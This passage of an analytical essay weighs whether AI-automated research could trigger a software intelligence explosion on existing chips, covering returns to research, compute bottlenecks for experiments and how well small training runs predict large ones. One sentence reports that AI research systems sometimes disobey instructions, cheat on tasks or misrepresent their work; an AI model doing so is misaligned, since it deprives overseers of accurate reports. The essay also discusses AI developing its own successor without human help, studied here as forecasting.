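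Diminishing returns also needn't take the form Felten gives them. Moravec found that growth at a rate of *x*(1 + log *x*) produces a double exponential, in which log *x* itself grows roughly exponentially. Here the logarithm multiplies a process that would already be exponential, whereas in Felten's version it is the whole rate of growth. So "logarithmic returns" could mean almost no acceleration or a great deal, depending on whether a fixed amount of research adds a fixed amount of computing speed or a fixed percentage. Moore's law looked like a fixed percentage for decades, but only because companies kept increasing the research.

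### Loops that take seconds and loops that take decades

Hardware has some of the longest generation times of any loop that could improve AI. In Ord's examples, an AI might redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better way of training the next model takes months to have an effect, and a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, could take decades.

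The fastest loops can't simply replace the slow ones. Ord expects an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly, because the underlying model stays the same. He also expects every loop to have some minimum duration, even after AI has greatly shortened the loop.

This leads him to a plausible sequence for an explosion. AI progress starts at the exponential rate human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and then levels off as improvements run out. The chip loop in the table follows the middle of this sequence, speeding up for about four generations before it settles.

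Even without an asymptote, the higher rate of progress could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Faster design alone won't give chips a tenfold speedup, since even instant design would make the cycle less than five times faster.

A company can keep improving its models while a factory makes its chips. If training a new model takes three months, the company can train four in succession during a year of manufacture. Suppose each model were 1.5 times as efficient as the one before, and the new chips would double effective compute. By the time the chips arrived, the software improvements would already have multiplied effective compute by about five.

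## How far can AI get on the chips that already exist?

A developer waiting for better chips can still do more with the ones it has. It can give its AI a larger share of them or improve the software so that each chip does more. If AI can get far enough this way, the time it takes to build hardware matters much less.

### How many AI researchers fit on one company's chips?

The hardware overhang exists because training a leading AI system takes a huge number of chips, while running one copy of the finished system takes only a small fraction of them. If that system can do research, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it on research as soon as training ends.

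Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on how many tokens OpenAI's chips can produce, which they put at roughly ten trillion a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, because models produced that many on average in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research skills. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because they allow for an error of about ten times in either direction.

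The calculation measures work in tokens, but a model that writes 500,000 tokens may not have done a day's worth of useful work. It also includes all the compute OpenAI has for running models, much of which serves customers. Still, on the central estimate, a tenth of that compute would support 2 million AI researchers, while leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from Forethought, uses a lower starting point of 30,000 top experts who each think at 30 times human speed. They could do as much thinking in a given time as 900,000 such experts thinking at human speed, and they might be more useful, because some research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

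A thousand times as many researchers would make progress less than a thousand times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work. If progress rose only with the square root of their number, it would be about 32 times faster. Ramez Naam, the software engineer who cited Intel as a case of self-improvement, doubts that large groups of agents work as well as many people believe, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on an economics blog.

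### What if the chips are already busy?

An overhang matters less if every chip is already in use, and AI developers seem to be short of compute, partly because they lack electricity. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute might be rising, which would be unlikely if developers had many idle chips.

A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research, at the cost of some revenue. If research uses a third of its compute, moving everything to research would triple research compute, though the company could do this only once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, tripling research compute equals about eleven months of ordinary growth.

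A developer can also buy or rent chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better models earn more money, which pays for more compute. They think this already happens within individual AI companies. Renting machines that are already running is much faster than designing new ones, but the previous users lose that compute.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has also grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. The longer it takes to develop an AI that can do research, the more copies of it the available chips can run at the start, unless each copy also needs more compute.

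The critic is still right that reassigning chips gives only a one-time increase in the number of AI researchers. After that, AI research can keep growing on the same chips only if better software lets each researcher use less compute or do better work with the same amount.

### When does software progress speed up?

Software has improved quickly for years. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

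*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen to about a third each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute tenfold in about 11 months. If hardware stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase would take about 25 months, so progress would continue at less than half its current speed.

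It might also accelerate if AI did the research. The standard way to model this comes from work on innovation by the economist Charles Jones, published in 1995. Ord gives the central equation as

*dA*/*dt* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*A* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If the number of researchers stays the same and *β* is positive, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls over time.

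Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute they run on. Substituting this into the equation gives

*dA*/*dt* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. With *C* fixed, this rate rises as the software improves only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>, but it also makes further improvements harder, which divides the rate by 2<sup>*β*</sup>. Most researchers write the condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research effort.

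This condition does not depend on the amount of compute. Doubling the number of chips would make progress 2<sup>*λ*</sup> times faster from the start, but it would not change whether progress accelerates. If the model is right, and research needs no compute beyond what the AI researchers run on, an explosion is possible on a fixed number of chips.

Ord uses *r* differently, for the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both versions equal 1 when *λ* = *β* but otherwise generally differ. For example, when *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the usual *r* is 2 and Ord's is 1.5.

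The table uses the usual *r*, with *λ* = 1. It assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 111 months |
| 1 | The same | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 15 months |

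Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Progress continues when *r* is below 1, but slows. In the bottom row, the tenth doubling takes only about a week. A real developer couldn't keep up that pace if every improvement required a three-month training run.

### How good are the estimates of *r*?

When software improves at a constant rate, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, because the extra effort has to exactly offset the increasing difficulty. If research effort doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, *r* is 1.5.

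In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort and took the rate of software improvement from earlier studies. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% credible interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two areas, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of the threshold, so software progress there could either accelerate or fade.

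Ho and Whitfill acknowledge problems with the data. Counting papers in one area misses ideas borrowed from another, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software improvement for each area, so they had to assume steady progress.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7 times and its staff about 2.3 times, while language models became about three times more efficient to train. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, its share of research spending. From these figures, they estimate *r* at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

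This method may underestimate *r* because it leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic researchers' resources have probably grown more slowly than AI companies'. If so, including academic research would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

The estimates could also be too high, which matters more for the objection. Chan and colleagues point out that they all come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of what looks like better software may have worked only because researchers had more chips. The transformer, for example, greatly improves large training runs but makes relatively little difference to small ones. On a fixed number of chips, *r* would then be lower than the historical estimates. It would be lower still if experiments also need compute. Ho and Whitfill make one simple correction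 for this, which divides all their estimates by about three and puts every one below 1.

The estimates of *r* also measure something slightly different from the quantity the model uses. They are based on the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the two would give similar values of *r*. They cite a study that found the price of using AI at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop.

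Having more AI researchers also differs from having smarter ones. Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion", and he regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill agree that more AI researchers alone may not achieve much, since even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, so an *r* for intelligence could be lower.

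The Jones model was made for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. It has no firm limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so with enough researchers it predicts almost immediate infinite progress. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinite copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments. The model is probably more useful for asking whether progress would speed up than for predicting how fast it would go.

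### The argument for a software explosion

Chan and colleagues do use it to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. On these values, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months of fully automated research.

A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, though they hope that the ratio *r* is more reliable than *λ* or *β* separately. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months rather than 17, which is a fairly small change. But with an *r* of 0.96, the speedup would never happen.

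AI progress also faces other limits, including data. Chan and colleagues accept that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can get around this in mathematics and programming, where it can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. The same approach works to some extent in AI research, where agents can often test a change and measure the result. Progress in biology may depend much more on slow and expensive real-world measurements.

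Research tasks that AI cannot yet do are another limit. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome this limit. But they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else down.

They conclude only that there is a coherent route to a software explosion and that it fits the existing evidence, some of which is mixed or indirect. Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It cites another estimate of *r* that allows for improvements other than efficiency, with a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. These views are not fully independent, because Tom Davidson of Forethought helped produce that estimate and co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

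### How much better could the software get?

Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall as software approaches its limits. Forethought estimates how far away those limits are by comparing AI with the human brain. It supposes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes about 10<sup>29</sup> calculations. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so software could become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning.

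Forethought guesses that software could improve by another factor of ten million beyond the brain's efficiency, for a total of about 12 orders of magnitude, but describes the uncertainty as very wide. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but nobody knows whether ordinary chips can run whatever makes it so efficient. No existing example supports the estimated gains beyond the brain.

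Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI has automated AI research. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress. The paper's overall guess is that software alone has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

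The ten doublings in the table use up only three orders of magnitude. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows at about that point, and further acceleration requires new hardware. Forethought estimates that 13 orders of magnitude would amount to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so three orders would give roughly one. That might be enough to make an AI a much better chip designer, but it would probably fall short of what most people mean by superintelligence.

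Software progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps whose compute requirements add together. Suppose each step uses half the compute. If AI makes one step ten times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times more efficient. Making that step a hundred times more efficient raises the overall gain to just under 2 times. Progress would be very quick for a while and then nearly stop, unless AI could start improving the other step too.

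Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. They also warn that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other useful work.

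### How much AI research does AI already do?

The clearest change is in programming. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically every part of the company, and Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding or technical design.

Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic's other measure is more informative. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That is a very fast increase, but the remaining work may be harder to automate. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast.

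The best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could manage only tasks of a few seconds. They have also found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. An automated pipeline went through the whole process of generating ideas, running experiments and writing a paper, which then passed peer review at a workshop. (Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than main conferences.)

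AI systems still make mistakes that researchers would have to catch. Chan and colleagues say these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. GPT-6, one of OpenAI's newest models, fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete. But some extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028, AI will be able to complete research projects that last months.

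In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the end of this trend as an AI that can design and develop its successor without human help. It said "we are not there yet", but that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### Is the software loop sustaining itself yet?

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion, which also requires productivity gains that outweigh the increasing difficulty of further progress. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

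Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises by 1%
- how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises by 1%

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. This resembles the condition on *r*, but it doesn't assume that AI has taken over all the research, so researchers can apply it to the present.

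Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

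On these figures, the loop is not self-sustaining, but it is not very far off. Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing. The estimate relies heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a note from METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

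Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the gap is much larger. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with other technologies. But he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the gain per point would have to be only about 1.7 times as large. Estimates of the same loop can easily differ by several times when the data are this poor. Naam says better data are needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

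According to Noahpinion, Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, and that diminishing returns mean each further improvement takes more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. These are good reasons to expect *β* to be positive, but the standard model already includes a positive *β*. Progress can still accelerate if AI labour grows enough to compensate.

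The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about that labour. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has recently made startling progress, because persistence helps in both and both contain many easy improvements that nobody has tried. The comparison is reasonable for coding and small algorithmic changes, but weaker for ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model, which takes much more computation than checking a formal proof.

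Naam's other main argument was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. But Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has since acknowledged its pace could be twice what it was in 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse thinks this means Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the definition Anthropic gave in June required an AI that could develop its successor on its own, and researchers could double their pace with AI's help long before AI could do that.

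METR has since studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company. In a report quoted by Noahpinion, it guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the report led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner, though he thinks some of them are overreacting. He sees a somewhat less than 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027.

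The report is the best evidence so far against Naam's claim that nothing has sped up, although it uses Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that outsiders can't check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. But Anthropic's compute could have been growing at its usual rate, so we can't infer from the acceleration how much faster its models would have improved on a fixed number of chips.

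## Do experiments bring the hardware limit back?

AI developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, each of which occupies chips for hours, days or weeks. Even if AI produces a thousand times as many ideas, a developer can't test them a thousand times as fast on the same chips.

The most important version of the hardware objection is now that finding a better algorithm takes compute, even though the algorithm itself needs no factory. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software explosion, though he thinks such an explosion is plausible.

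An obvious answer is that AI researchers would waste far less compute. They could plan each experiment so well that progress became very fast and stayed fast. Sceptics reply that progress would slow down again, because even when every experiment is as efficient as possible, each further improvement is harder to find than the last and takes more experiments.

### How much compute goes to experiments?

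Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About 10% of it paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimate that the companies' final training runs accounted for about 23% and 12% of the total, respectively. These estimates have wide margins of error and measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

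Even people who expect a fast takeoff plan for a lot of experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, allocates 35% of a leading company's compute to research experiments and only 5–10% to running the AI researchers. That large share doesn't prove that experiments limit progress.

### What happens when only one input grows?

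Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs. Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. All three start at 1.

*Y* = (*aK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

The weight *a* reflects how much compute matters at the start, and *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily labour can replace compute. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative and compute sets a ceiling.

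If compute stays at 1 and *ρ* is negative, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks to zero as *L* grows without limit, so *Y* approaches a ceiling of *a*<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. When compute and labour have equal weights, *a* is ½. An elasticity of 0.5 then makes *ρ* equal to −1 and the ceiling 2. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, because instant thinking would only double its speed. An elasticity of about 0.83 makes *ρ* equal to −0.2 and raises the ceiling to 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32.

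The table shows how much faster progress becomes with more researchers and the same compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

The elasticity makes fairly little difference with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times, which existing chips might support, it determines whether progress becomes twice as fast or 32 times as fast.

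The ceiling also depends on the equal weights, which Davidson uses throughout. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 7.6.

The ceiling applies to research effort, and software also gets harder to improve. This changes the condition for acceleration from the previous section, where progress sped up if *r* was above 1:

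- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition stays the same.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* has to be above 1/(1 − *a*), which is 3 when compute has two-thirds of the weight. This has the same effect as Ho and Whitfill's correction for experiments, which put all their estimates below the threshold.
- If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute only if improvements get easier to find as software advances. Human researchers alone would then be enough for an explosion, which seems unlikely.

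### What companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research, inferring it from how companies responded to prices. If the price of compute relative to wages halves, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use 2<sup>*σ*</sup> times as much compute per employee, where *σ* is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, the company uses four times as much compute per employee and doubles its spending on compute relative to wages, while at 0.5 it uses only 1.4 times as much and its relative spending falls.

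The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute came from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

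Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they estimated it as a third of each company's training compute in every year. They based this ratio on a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

Their simpler model, in which research needs raw compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58. Labour could then easily replace compute, and a software explosion would be possible if *r* was high enough. Their other model counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

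The result reverses because the two models use different prices. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply over the period while companies spent a growing share of their money on it, so they must have been using compute in place of other things. The other uses the price of an experiment of near-frontier size, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. If companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments as the price went up, they presumably couldn't do without them.

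Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict company pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the middle column is on the other side of 1. It is close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, but the more optimistic result still depends on how one prices a chip.

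The right-hand column has a bigger problem, which is that research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments at each company never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, the equation only tests whether companies employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute, for a given amount of training compute. They didn't, but this is weak evidence that experiments are indispensable, because a fast-growing company might hire just as many people at almost any wage.

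The assumption of a constant ratio also looks false. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5, the flagship model of 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu also found that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's budget in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, though the two sources may define training differently.

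Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the findings suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but say it is unclear whether they must.

### Can estimates from other industries settle it?

Without good data on AI, sceptics have used estimates from other parts of the economy. Davidson reports a range equivalent to elasticities of about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its current speed. He quotes Epoch AI's argument that an elasticity of 0.7, the estimate for American manufacturing, would end a software explosion before software became ten times more efficient.

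Davidson replies that such estimates are hard to get right and usually come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An explosion would change that ratio by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings in the table, but a sceptic can answer that it is equally a reason to distrust the elasticity of 1 that Forethought's earlier report on the software explosion assumed.

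He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A company with a sudden surplus of workers may have no use for them next year but could reorganise itself around them within ten years. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. A sceptic would say that companies have to test new ways of working, and for AI research those tests would mean running more experiments.

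Economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, while an intelligence explosion would also bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. If they had a fixed amount of compute in mind, the elasticity would have to be above 0.7, because an elasticity of 0.7 caps the speed-up at five times. But this evidence is only eight guesses, and a sceptic can also reply that intelligence helps only as far as it gets more out of each experiment.

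Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would make progress at least ten times faster, and probably at least thirty times. They could choose better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so he thinks manufacturing data exaggerate the bottleneck. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. That seems reasonable, because nobody has seen research like this, and the ceiling is very sensitive to the weight given to compute.

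He also argues that the formula treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. But there may be many routes to better AI, and developers need only one that doesn't use much compute. They might improve the scaffolding around a model, for example, or its training data. Sceptics can answer that these routes have limits too. Ord expects improvements in scaffolding to run out quickly, and making synthetic data takes a lot of compute. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will use 20% of its compute for this.

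Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious limit only in the later stages of an explosion. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says that an elasticity of 0.83 rather than 1 makes little difference in the early stages, when labour has grown by up to a thousandfold. But in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times faster at 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1, which seems a fairly big difference.

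### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability and run twice as many AI researchers. Neither input is fixed, so the ceiling disappears. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and progress accelerates as long as *r* is above 1.

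The sceptic answers that experiments at a fixed level of ability become less and less useful. Researchers need to know what will work in the next frontier model, so they need experiments nearly as large as that model. A better algorithm doesn't let them run more of these experiments, because the developer will also use it in the frontier model. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten experiments, each a tenth the size of its largest run. After software becomes a hundred times more efficient, all of its models are much better, but it can still run only ten such experiments.

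Davidson responds that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, but it didn't. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips during that time, so the number of these experiments that the world could run fell.

This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but the growth in hardware may have helped in another way. In a separate comment, Davidson suggests that each new scale of hardware may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining, the main stage of training, by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep finding improvements at the old scales.

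### How well do small experiments predict large ones?

If researchers can learn about large models from small ones, they can run many more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model as a number, *x*. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size are just as informative, *x* is 1,000, and a company can run a thousand times as many. But a constant *x*, however large, raises the number of useful experiments only once, so it doesn't change whether progress keeps accelerating. For the limit to go away, researchers have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones as AI advances.

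Developers already extrapolate from small training runs to much larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites researchers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from models that used a thousand times less compute. It adds that small experiments alone can't show whether such a prediction will hold, so someone has to train a larger model to check.

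In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the most detailed recent study, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) from Meta and New York University investigated why scaling laws had seemed unreliable for small models. These laws are formulas for how a model's errors fall as it gets larger and sees more data. The team fitted the formulas to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million.

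Lourie and colleagues found that the main problem was poor tuning. Before training, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, no pattern was visible. With 64 combinations, the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. About 8% of combinations came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28% for models with 134 million parameters.

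This is encouraging for Davidson's side, because the remedy is patient work on models that need little compute. The smallest ones train in under an hour on one chip, so trying 256 combinations takes less than eleven days on that chip. Lourie and colleagues demonstrated the method on the question of where certain layers should go in a transformer, which had taken the field years to settle. Their experiments on small models clearly showed that one arrangement works better as models grow.

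But their largest model was 250 times smaller than the 67-billion-parameter model. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate exact numbers, and recommend using small experiments to understand how a design behaves as it grows. They also expect research on training data to need different methods.

For data, small experiments seem to be good at ranking options. Developers have to decide how much of the training text should be code, web pages, books and so on. *Olmix* (2026) found that models with more than 15 million parameters rank such mixtures in much the same order as models with a billion. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports that predictions from 512 runs at a supposed one million parameters largely preserved the order at a billion, though with more uncertainty, since it had only 64 large models to compare. (Those runs come from an earlier project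 called RegMix, and *Olmix* found that RegMix's smallest models really had about 15 million parameters.)

Training settings can also skew the results of small experiments that compare data mixtures. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) points out that these studies usually train every small model with the same settings, regardless of the data. A mixture might then look bad only because the settings didn't suit it.

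*Predictable Scaling* (2026) used small models to predict which changes would improve two large commercial systems that recommend content, and cut the compute for testing by 79–88%. On the larger system, the small models' raw predictions of clicks were off by about twice the normal measurement noise, but a statistical correction brought the errors below the noise. The test covered only 21 proposed changes, and recommendation systems may behave differently from language models.

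These studies are strong evidence that useful experiments don't always have to be close to frontier size. But they mostly test modest changes to familiar designs, and a billion parameters is small for a language model today. An AI that relied on small experiments might have missed how good the transformer was, since its advantage shows mainly in large training runs.

### Which measurements would decide the matter?

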